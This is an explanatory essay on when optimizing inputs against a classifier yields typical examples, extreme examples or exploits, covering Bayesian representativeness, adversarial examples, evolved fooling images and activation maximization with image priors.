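# When optimizing against a classifier gives typical examples and when it gives exploits

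## What a high classifier score does and does not say about an example

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it a score for belonging to a category, such as "lion". Engineers mostly build classifiers to sort things that already exist, but a program can also use one to generate images. It starts with an image, changes it to raise the lion score, and repeats. This search can end in a typical picture of a lion, or in grey static that the classifier labels a lion with 99% confidence even though no person can see an animal in it.

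Static that a classifier scores highly is easy to make. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started from random pixels and adjusted them step by step to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class until it passed 90%. In almost all cases the final image still looked like noise. For a few classes, in the networks most resistant to deliberate tampering, it looked like a dog, a horse or a deer. The procedure and the classification task were the same for every network, so something else must determine whether the image resembles the chosen class or noise.

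### Terms

Here, "classifier" also includes reward models, which people train on human or model preferences to score a language model's responses, and networks that predict a protein's structure and score the prediction. Confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the target category. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the probability of the alternatives, so a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 0.9975 to log-odds of about 6. Log-odds are useful because they keep growing when confidence levels off just below 1.

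The generator is whatever produces the candidates, which may be raw pixels, an evolving population of images, a trained generative model, or a language model. The search procedure is the method for finding candidates with high scores. Gradient ascent repeatedly makes the small change to the input that raises the score fastest. Evolution mutates candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Another option is to train the generator itself until its ordinary output scores well.

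A prior is a constraint or probability distribution that makes some candidates more likely than others before the classifier scores them. A good generative model of photographs imposes a strong prior, because nearly all its outputs lie near the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains realistic inputs. Optimizing raw pixels directly imposes almost no prior.

Three things can come out of a search:

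- A prototype is a central example of the category, from a region where real members are common: an adult lion on dry grass.
- An extreme example is a real member far from the centre, usually on the side away from other categories. Think of a lion with so much mane that nobody could take it for a puma, though hardly any lion looks like that.
- An exploit scores high without belonging to the category, by the standard the classifier was meant to capture. The static is an exploit.

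The score alone does not distinguish these, because all three score high. Distinguishing them requires a standard the search did not use, such as a panel of people, another model, a laboratory test or an answer that someone can check.

### Good examples, according to people and according to Bayes' rule

Psychologists base their account of prototypes on what people say. Rosch and Mervis (1975) used the word for the clearest cases and best examples of a category. *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch's 1978 summary of this research, reports that people agree strongly about which members are good examples even where they disagree about the category's boundary. We might call a penguin "technically" a bird, but the word would sound odd applied to a robin.

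Rosch found that the more typical members of a category share more attributes with its other members and fewer with members of contrasting categories. In natural categories, these two properties occur together so closely that she considered it artificial to separate them in experiments. A search that maximizes a classifier's score does separate them, because it selects for difference from the contrasting categories and may not preserve similarity to the category itself.

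Bayes' rule shows why. Write A for the category and x for the example:

p(A | x) = p(x | A) × p(A) / p(x)

The left side is the probability of the category given the example, which a classifier estimates. On the right, p(x | A) is how often the category produces this example, p(A) is the category's base rate, and p(x) is how often the example turns up from any source. The base rate is constant, so it doesn't affect which x scores highest, but dividing by p(x) does. Maximizing p(x | A) finds the most common kind of lion, whereas maximizing p(A | x) finds an input that is common among lions relative to how common it is overall. An input that is rare among lions can still have a very high ratio if it is even rarer elsewhere.

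That ratio is a reasonable thing to care about. *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) proposed measuring how good an example x is of A by the logarithm of p(x | A) divided by the average probability of x under the alternatives. This is how much seeing x shifts the log-odds of A from the value set by the base rates. In the paper's illustration, a fair coin produces HHTHT and HHHHH with the same probability, 1 in 32, yet people find HHTHT the better example of fair tossing. If the alternatives are a two-headed coin and a coin weighted 3 to 2 toward heads, the measure is 0.59 for HHTHT and −2.85 for HHHHH. The difference comes entirely from the alternatives, so someone who had never heard of trick coins would have no reason to prefer either sequence.

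The measure also does fairly well on pictures. In *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database* (Abbott, Heller and colleagues, 2011), 500 people rated 1,809 photographs in 50 categories from 1 (a very bad example) to 7 (a very good one). The ten photographs per category that a likelihood-ratio score ranked highest averaged 5.23, compared with 4.89 for the top ten by plain likelihood and 4.76 for the top ten by closeness to a prototype. Over all the images, the ratio's correlation with the ratings was only 0.35, but the other measures' correlations were 0.22 or less. Every candidate was a real photograph that already carried the label, so the test doesn't show what the score would favour among all possible arrangements of pixels.

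### The most confident example for a perfect classifier

Suppose that each input is a single number x. Members of the target category A follow a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation 1, written N(1,1). Members of the only other category, B, follow N(−1,1), and the two are equally common. The correct log-odds are the difference between the logarithms of the two curves:

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

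No classifier can do better from x alone than one that outputs 2x, though it still gets about 16% of cases wrong because the curves overlap. Here are its outputs at several points, next to how common members of A are at each point.

| x | Log-odds | Confidence in A | Density of A, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.135 |
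| 4.2 | 8.4 | 0.9998 | 0.006 |

The centre of category A, at a value of 1, scores 0.881. A value of 3, two standard deviations further out, scores 0.9975, although members of A are only 13.5% as dense there. More training data would not change this, because B almost never produces a 3, so a 3 really is better evidence of A than a 1 is. A search for maximal confidence will therefore pass the centre and keep moving outward until it is stopped.

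Between −1 and 1, moving right makes x both more typical of A and more certain to be A. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) shows for the general one-dimensional case that where the overall density is rising, confidence must also rise if the target category's density is rising and the other's is falling. Well-separated categories meet that condition over most of the region between them. Past x = 1, the densities of A and B both fall, B's proportionally faster, so the classifier's score for A keeps rising while x becomes less typical of A.

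How far the most confident example is from the prototype depends on the alternatives, as it did with the coins. If we replace B with a broad background category centred on 0 with standard deviation 3, so that it surrounds A on both sides, the log-odds peak at x = 1.125, very close to A's centre, and fall in both directions. Confidence is only 0.76 at that peak and drops to 0.40 at x = 3. So the most confident example can be nearly the prototype when the classifier has been trained to distinguish the category from alternatives all around it, which a classifier trained only on lions and pumas has not.

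### A small error in ten thousand places

The worst outcome described so far is an extreme example. An exploit is possible only if the classifier is wrong somewhere, though the error can be small.

Suppose every input has 10,000 further coordinates that are unrelated to the category. In both A and B, each of them has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The correct weight on each is zero, but the learned classifier gives each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Its score is otherwise the correct 2x. On ordinary inputs, the contributions from the extra coordinates nearly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 2 for the 2x term. The classifier therefore gets about three more inputs wrong in every ten thousand, a difference no ordinary test set would show.

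Now suppose a search moves every coordinate by one standard deviation in whichever direction raises the classifier's log-odds. The relevant coordinate goes up by 1 and adds 2. Each irrelevant one moves by 0.1 and adds 0.001, which comes to 10 over 10,000 coordinates. The log-odds rise by 12, but the 10 from irrelevant coordinates is false evidence. Each coordinate still has an ordinary value, but random sampling would practically never shift them all in the direction that raises the log-odds, because that moves the irrelevant coordinates' total contribution by 100 of its standard deviations.

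The exploit is easy to see if we start from the other category. If an example starts at x = −1, the centre of B, and we change only the irrelevant coordinates, the learned log-odds rise from −2 to 8 and the confidence rises from 0.12 to 0.9997. The correct confidence is still 0.12, because x hasn't changed.

Best-of-n sampling on the same flawed classifier goes quite differently. Draw 1,000 inputs from A and keep the one with the highest score. On average the winner's log-odds exceed the category's average by about 6.5, of which about 0.02 is false. It lands near x = 4.2, valid and very extreme. Random draws differ far more in their true score than in the sum of their false contributions, so selection acts almost entirely on the true part. In this example the false share stays at one part in 400 however many samples one draws. (An error with more frequent large values could behave much worse,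 and that possibility is central to the theory of best-of-n sampling.)

| Search on the same learned classifier | Rise in log-odds | True part | False part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate moves one standard deviation | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Plain gradient ascent, stopped at the same rise | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Best of 1,000 samples from A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.02 |

The middle row shows that using gradients does not by itself cause the damage seen in the top row. Plain gradient ascent moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight, so it mostly moves x, and it reaches x = 5.8 with a modest false component. The damage in the top row comes from a rule that gives 10,000 small errors as much room to move, relative to their normal range, as the one coordinate that matters. The result of a search therefore depends on how it measures step size.

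### The linear account and its critics

The arithmetic in the top row follows the linear account of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear score with n weights of average size m. Changing each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n. The total therefore grows with the number of coordinates, even though the limit on each change, ε, stays fixed. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the score rises by 10, which is the false 10 in the example.

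For a deep network, the same method uses the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range. The error rate of a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They explain that random noise does much less harm because, on average, noise centred on zero has no component along any fixed direction, including that of the classifier's weights. This is why sampling and directed search gave different results above.

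In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the claim that having more pixels makes a linear classifier easier to fool. Their first objection is that an image's ordinary score also grows with the number of pixels, so the effect of a small perturbation need not grow relative to it. When they enlarged the digit images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. They also built two classes of image that differ only in whether the right half is black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, and following its gradient turned a real member of one class into a real member of the other without producing an exploit along the way.

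These objections seem right. The worked example depends on having one informative coordinate and 10,000 useless ones, so the error grows with the dimension while the evidence does not. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation fits this example well. They argue that strong adversarial examples appear when the classifier's boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, since tilting there barely reduces accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance along such a direction is a millionth of the variance across it, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies 0.2% of the data. The boundary learned in the worked example is tilted by about 27 degrees.

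For deep networks, the evidence against a literally linear account is stronger. Piecewise-linear networks, a common type, divide the input space into regions and behave linearly inside each one. The linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. Small errors may still add up across many regions, but linearity alone does not explain why they line up.

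Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. They measured the number of independent directions of variation among images that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every point in it, so a search starting anywhere has only a short distance to go to reach an exploit. Across the 18 networks, the figure fell as resistance to tampering rose, as this explanation predicts. However, each search began from fully random pixels and stopped as soon as it reached 90%. Where the distance was short, the final images must have kept most of their starting noise, which varies in every direction, so the figure describes only what this particular search finds. The measurement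 still establishes that exploits lie close to almost any starting point, which is what matters for a search with no prior.

### Scores far from the data

An adversarial example starts from a real image, but a search from scratch can end up much further from real images, in regions about which the training data gave the classifier no information. The classifier's score there depends on the shape of its scoring function.

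A linear score grows with distance from the boundary between classes. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) calls this notion of confidence fundamentally flawed, because a point far from all the data will usually be far from the boundary too, and so will be assigned to some class with near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect without searching for high-scoring inputs. They fed random noise to classifiers of handwritten digits and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50% confidence. A deep network failed on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those failures. A shallow linear classifier failed on 59.8%. A network of radial basis function units, each of which responds only near one learned point, failed on none. However, such units generalize poorly, since they barely respond to a familiar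 object that has moved or turned.

*Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) calls the general fault overgeneralization. Ordinary networks separate classes well but do not confine a class to the region where its examples lie. The output format makes this worse. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) points out that a standard classifier's probabilities always sum to 1, so no output can mean "none of these". A model that instead estimates p(image | class) for each class can give all of them a low value.

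Whether optimizing against a classifier gives typical examples or exploits therefore depends partly on whether the search moves every coordinate freely or picks among finished candidates. The prior matters as much. The 1,000 samples above all came from A, so every one of them was a member before the classifier scored it. The result also depends on how the classifier behaves away from its training data, including whether it ever had to separate the category from things unlike any category, and on whether anyone retrains it on what the search finds. Adding the doctored members of B to the training set, correctly labelled, would push those 10,000 false weights back toward zero, and the search would have to find some other mistake. The last factor is the amount of optimization, which can be measured by counting gradient steps or samples, or by the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution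 of optimized outputs has moved from what the generator would have produced without any score.

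## Fooling images evolved against image classifiers

The best-known exploits of an image classifier came from a search with almost no prior. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images, keeping the ones a classifier scored highest for each category. They had hoped for recognizable pictures but mostly got patterns that people could not recognize, many of which the classifier labelled with over 99% confidence. They called these patterns "fooling images".

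### The 2014 experiment

The main target was AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection with 1.3 million training images. Its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, which was close to the best performance at the time. The other target was LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and got 0.94% of its test digits wrong.

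The search used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. At each step it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. The mutated image replaces the stored image in any category where it scores higher, so a mutated copy of the lizard image can become the new strawberry image even if it scores lower as a lizard.

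Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running the network at every position produces the image, and evolution changes the network instead of the pixels. Since the network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, its images tend to have symmetry and repetition. This gives the search a weak prior that makes static unlikely but doesn't favour a lion over any other regular pattern.

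LeNet was easy to fool with either encoding. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for images that did not look like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across categories was only 21.59%, although 45 categories had reached 99%. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a typical CPPN champion could not be distinguished from a typical photograph by its score.

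Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images without evolution, using gradient ascent. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, they reached 99.99% confidence with images that were again mostly unrecognizable. Constraining the images, for example by blurring them slightly at each step, made them more recognizable and slightly lowered the confidence.

### Features that distinguish a category

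The CPPN images had some features of their target classes. The champion for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, but did not show a starfish. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that evolution needs to produce only the features that distinguish a category, not all the features its members typically have. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because orange on blue is evidence for "starfish" even if the picture shows no arms.

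Many of the images repeated one element. CPPNs produce repetition anyway, so the repeats might not have affected the score. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence fell slightly, which shows that implausible repetition can raise the score. They also took the fall as a sign that such networks learn local features more than the overall structure of objects, but a small drop is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

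Cats and dogs were harder to fake. This may be because ImageNet has many breeds, so an image that scores well as a Japanese spaniel must also score badly as a Blenheim spaniel, and generic dog features are not enough. This fits the earlier point that the most confident example depends on the alternatives. Another possible reason is that the network had seen more cats and dogs in training than most other things. The experiment could not separate the two explanations.

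At first, only the experimenters themselves had judged the images unrecognizable. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this judgment on 200 people, who saw 48 of the CPPN images and chose between AlexNet's label and a label from another image. Participants agreed with AlexNet 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement when people chose from all 48 labels, about 10% compared with 2% by chance. They then ran a harder test, in which the wrong labels shared visible features with the image. For an orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement dropped to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

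People can apparently see the same colours and textures that raise the score, and can use them to rule out an unrelated label, but usually cannot identify an object from them. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few exceptions accounted for much of the agreement, including an image of a chain-link fence that looked like one. A chain-link fence is little more than a repeated texture, so the features that distinguish it also make up most of its appearance. For such a category, maximizing the score can give a valid example even without a good prior.

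### The same encoding with people choosing

CPPNs can draw recognizable things. On the website Picbreeder, a visitor saw 15 CPPN images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Visitors could publish their results, and others could keep breeding from them. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted over 7,000 published images from more than 140,000 generations. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, note that the vast majority of possible CPPN images are uninterpretable blobs. But users found a skull, an apple, a car and thousands of other interesting pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues showed Picbreeder images to AlexNet, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had given the image.

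So the encoding could express valid images, and AlexNet could recognize some of them. The obvious explanation for the fooling images is that AlexNet's score did not require validity, whereas people's choices tended to favour it. Picbreeder's users also mostly had no fixed goal, which may matter a great deal. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set six Picbreeder images as targets for the same algorithm and encoding, rewarding resemblance to the target. The search failed to reproduce the more complex ones. Users had originally reached the skull in 74 generations, through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that rewards only resemblance to a skull does not favour such intermediate images.

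Evolution toward a fixed goal might have missed recognizable pictures even with a perfect judge, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The 2014 search reached the confidence AlexNet gives to real photographs, and from there, making an image a valid example of its class could raise the score only slightly. A more capable search would have had the same problem.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced Picbreeder's users with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and let it follow its own preferences. The model bred some recognizable pictures, but the collection looked less varied than the human one. The researchers tried to increase the variety by prompting the model with up to 1,000 different personalities. When they used many personalities, 10–20% of the collection consisted of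 uninterpretable, finely detailed patterns, which they compare to adversarial attacks. One of their automatic measures of variety, based on captions written by the same model, scored the 1,000-personality collections at 0.734 and the human collection at 0.730. The exploits therefore fooled both the model that selected the images and the measure meant to evaluate them.

### Transfer to other networks

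Many fooling images also fool networks they were not evolved against. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the ImageNet network from different random starting weights and evolved CPPN images against each. The other copy gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, about a fifth of the images kept their label. Random agreement among 1,000 labels would be around 0.1%. Many of the images must use features that different networks learn from the same photographs, while others fool only the network they were evolved against.

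Averaging several networks' scores should remove some of the errors specific to one network, but not the errors they all share. Against the average of three networks, evolved images still reached 90% confidence in 231 categories after 4,000 generations, and the median confidence was 65.2%. This was a fairly weak test because two of the three networks had nearly the same architecture.

### Retraining with a category for fooling images

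In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) hold that when someone optimizes noise against a good classifier, its confidence should either stay low or rise only as the noise comes to resemble a real member of the class. Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep confidence low by collecting fooling images, adding them to the training set as a separate category, and training a new network.

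Retraining on fooling images did not stop digit classifiers from being fooled. In a series of 15 networks, the images that fooled each one were added to the training set for the next. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell as low as 72.5%, but returned to 99.15% for the last network, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

For ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new category had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary one, and without that imbalance the retraining did not prevent fooling. The gain also had a cost. Shown 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder, the new network put 45 of them in the fooling category. It had learned what CPPN images look like in general, so it rejected valid pictures in that style along with the exploits. The experimenters suspect that digits did not benefit because CPPN images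 are harder to tell from pen strokes than from photographs. (Generative adversarial networks also retrain a classifier on what fools it, but they do so continually while the generator learns.)

### The 2025 replication

AlexNet dates from 2012, and better classifiers might be harder to fool. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet, on ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer. They ran both encodings for roughly as long as in the original experiment, and then with 50,000 classifier queries per category.

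They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which gives the paper its name. It starts from a black image, sets a random colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, and keeps the change if confidence in the target category rises. The table gives median confidence across the 1,000 categories.

| Classifier | CPPN, original length | Pixels, original length | CPPN, 50,000 queries | Pixels, 50,000 queries | SPOOF | Pixels SPOOF changed |
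|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The AlexNet figures at the original search length are close to those from 2014. But AlexNet appeared to resist static mostly because the search was short. With about six times as many queries, independent pixels reached 99.91%. The transformer was the easiest to fool with static, and ResNet-50 resisted both original methods best.

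SPOOF's images are nearly blank, with roughly 600 to 1,800 changed pixels scattered over a black canvas of 224 × 224 pixels. It is hard to find distinguishing features of any object in them, like the stitching in the "baseball". The process looks more like the worked example with 10,000 irrelevant coordinates. SPOOF's mean confidence was 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, well below the medians, so it did poorly on a minority of categories. It also worked less well when it started from random pixels than from a black or white canvas.

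Gupta and colleagues then retrained each classifier with an added fooling category. The median for direct pixel evolution against ResNet-50 fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. In the other eight combinations of classifier and search, the median fell by less than seven points or rose, though SPOOF had three times as many queries as before. CPPN evolution against AlexNet, which retraining had nearly stopped in 2014, fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, probably because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas the 2014 experiment trained a whole new network. Retraining the final layer can reweigh the features that earlier layers compute, but it can't add a feature that identifies CPPN images.

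### A category with an exact membership test

With images, the independent judges are people, who disagree about what belongs to a category. In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) ran a similar search using a category where membership is a matter of fact, computer programs that copy themselves. Each program was a sequence of nine instructions from an alphabet of 26. An exhaustive search had already shown that 36,171 of the 5.43 trillion possible sequences copy themselves. Gupta and Adami trained a classifier on most of these and an equal number of random non-replicators, and it reached 99.97% accuracy on a balanced test set.

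They then changed one instruction at a time, keeping each change that raised the classifier's confidence. All 1,560 runs reached 100% confidence, and none ended at a real replicator.

The test results were an early sign of this. The classifier wrongly accepted 2 of 3,618 random non-replicators. If that rate holds across the whole space, it accepts about 3 billion non-replicators, or some 80,000 for every real replicator, though an estimate based on two errors is rough. The search typically stopped three or four instructions away from the nearest real replicator. Fewer than 1% of all sequences lie within three changes of one, so the classifier's randomly sampled training data included few near misses.

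Six other kinds of classifier, all at least 99.9% accurate, did little better, with the partial exception of a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Searches using it found a real replicator in 12.7% of runs from uniform sequences and 26.0% of runs from random ones. Its mean confidence at the end was only 41% for uniform starts and 75% for random starts, the lowest of any classifier in both cases.

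## Activation maximization with constraints on the image

The searches that produced fooling images had a weak prior or none. Researchers use nearly the same search, called activation maximization, to study the inside of neural networks. They look for the image that gets the strongest response from one unit, which may be a class output such as "lion" or a unit in an earlier layer. They call the resulting pictures feature visualizations. They learn little about a unit from static, so they have added stronger and stronger constraints to get pictures that a person can interpret.

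### The procedure and its objective

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic step as

x ← x + η × ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's response and η is the step size. A program usually starts with faint random noise and runs it through the network. It then works backward through the layers to find how a small change to each pixel would affect the response, moves every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats this for a set number of steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

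Fleuret explains in *Optimizing inputs*, a lecture from his deep learning course, that this procedure fills the image with fine, high-frequency patterns. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unrealistic images from the score.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, write the penalized objective for a class y as a sum:

log p(y | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | y) plus a constant. Maximizing confidence alone favours rare images because confidence involves dividing by p(x), and adding log p(x) cancels that division. In the earlier example with two bell curves, confidence in A keeps rising as x increases, but the sum peaks at exactly x = 1, the centre of A.

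Each step of the search then has three parts:

x ← x + ε₁ × ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ × ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + noise

The log-prior term moves the image toward a generic picture of any class, and the log-confidence term moves it toward the target class. The noise keeps repeated searches from all ending at the same picture. Setting ε₁ to zero removes the prior term, so static counts as just as likely as a photograph.

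Nobody has an exact formula for p(x) over photographs, so every practical method uses a substitute, and the results depend heavily on which one.

### L2 penalties, blur and jitter

The simplest substitute is an L2 penalty, which charges for the sum of the squared pixel values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the network's score for the class, I is the image measured relative to the average training image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from a blank image and added the average back at the end. The pictures were understandable, but each one combined several aspects of the class's appearance.

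An L2 penalty limits how far the search goes but may barely change its direction. The flawed classifier from the worked example has one informative coordinate and 10,000 irrelevant ones. If we maximize its log-odds minus the sum of the squared coordinates, the search stops at x = 1 with log-odds of 2.5, of which 0.5 is false, the same one-fifth share as with plain gradient ascent. If the penalty instead measures each coordinate relative to its normal variation, the false part drops to 0.005. So a prior has to reflect how real examples vary, not just how large their values are.

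Blur and jitter use a little of that knowledge. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so blurring the image slightly at each step removes patterns that photographs rarely contain. Jitter moves the whole image by a few pixels between steps, so a pattern survives only if it raises the score in several positions. Fleuret's penalty adds up the squared differences between the image and a blurred copy of it, first at full size and then each time the image is shrunk by half.

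After 250 optimization steps against VGG16, an image classifier, Fleuret's pictures contain large, recognizable pieces of the target object, but the number and arrangement of the parts are wrong. The "king crab" has legs, along with rectangular shapes that Fleuret attributes to photographs of crabs served in restaurants. These pictures are composites of features that raise the classifier's score. A smoothness penalty discourages static, but it does not penalize a leg more for being in the wrong place, and an additional leg may raise the score further.

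Researchers also disagree about which score to maximize. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, because a search can raise the probability of "lion" just by lowering the scores of other classes. When they maximized the probability instead, the pictures looked worse. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* gives a different explanation for this, which is that the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the probability is close to zero, as it is at the start of a search. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability avoids that problem, and the logarithm is also the term that follows from Bayes' rule.

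### Learned image generators

A stronger constraint limits the search to images that a generator network can produce. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 numbers in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The search changed only those numbers. At each step the generator turned them into an image, the classifier scored the image, and the gradient ran back through both networks. The search also kept each number within a range based on real photographs.

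Many of the results look almost real, such as a single table lamp, with its base and shade, in the middle of the picture. When the generator worked from an earlier layer, where each number controls only a small patch, the search mostly produced repeated fragments. No number in that layer controls, for example, how many robins the picture contains. Numbers in the later layer describe the whole image, so they can keep its parts consistent.

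The generator might be supplying all this structure by itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes plus 1,000 altered ones. In one version, they cut the photographs in the altered classes into quarters and shuffled the pieces. In the others, they swapped the colour channels or blurred the images. With the same generator, searches for the altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colours or blur, matching the alteration used in training. So the classifier does store some overall structure, and the suggestion from the 2014 experiment that such networks learn mainly local features was too strong.

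Some classes still came out as blobs of texture or odd close-ups. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that these classes contain few standard views. In five of them, including school bus and tabby cat, only 2% to 18% of the training photographs showed the object in a standard view, compared with 19% to 49% in five classes that came out well. The researchers moved the standard views from the five difficult classes into new classes and retrained the classifier. Activation maximization on the new classes then produced a whole school bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet. This is the best evidence that activation maximization can find a prototype, and it suggests that the method can do so only when the category has a common central form.

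Maximizing the raw class score produced almost indistinguishable pictures for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". In a preliminary test, maximizing the class probability instead produced distinct patterns for the two classes, though Nguyen and colleagues could not fully interpret them. We would expect a difference like this, because only the probability depends on the competing class's score.

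### Typical members or the highest-scoring ones

A realistic picture can still be an extreme example. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* compares generated pictures of a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, with real photographs. The generated pictures resemble the nine training photographs with the highest cardoon scores, which are mostly close-ups of one plant against a green background. Randomly chosen cardoon photographs are much more varied.

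To get more typical pictures, the paper adds a learned prior on the generator's input numbers. The resulting images vary more and look more like the random photographs, but they are still less varied than real photographs. On a measure of similarity between images of the same class, they averaged 0.23, compared with 0.10 for photographs.

The paper also tests the generated images on Inception, a Google classifier that was not used in the search. Inception assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. Only about a fifth of the 2014 fooling images, which were made using AlexNet, kept their label when GoogLeNet classified them. The two tests differ in many ways, and Inception was trained on the same photographs as the classifier used in the search, so it may share some of its errors. Still, the difference between 59.6% and a fifth is large enough to suggest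 that the generator kept the search from exploiting many of the errors specific to one network.

The best version multiplied the log-prior term by only 0.00001 and the log-confidence term by 1. When the log-prior multiplier was large enough, the pictures became generic and no longer depended on the class. The images were already fairly realistic without the log-prior term, so most of the realism must have come from the generator.

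Some exploits remained. When the experimenters replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, some searches produced unrecognizable images with high-scoring captions. They suspected that the caption network was especially easy to fool.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produced coherent pictures without training a generator, by optimizing images against CLIP models. These models convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity between the picture's list and the caption's list, so a CLIP model can act as a classifier for any category that someone can describe.

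Their method builds the image from layers of different resolution:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ))

Each layer Pᵣ is a colour image of r × r pixels, where r runs from 1 to 224. The program enlarges every layer to full size, adds them up, and uses tanh to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. The 1 × 1 layer sets one colour for the whole image, while the 224 × 224 layer can change each pixel separately. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers at once for 100 steps.

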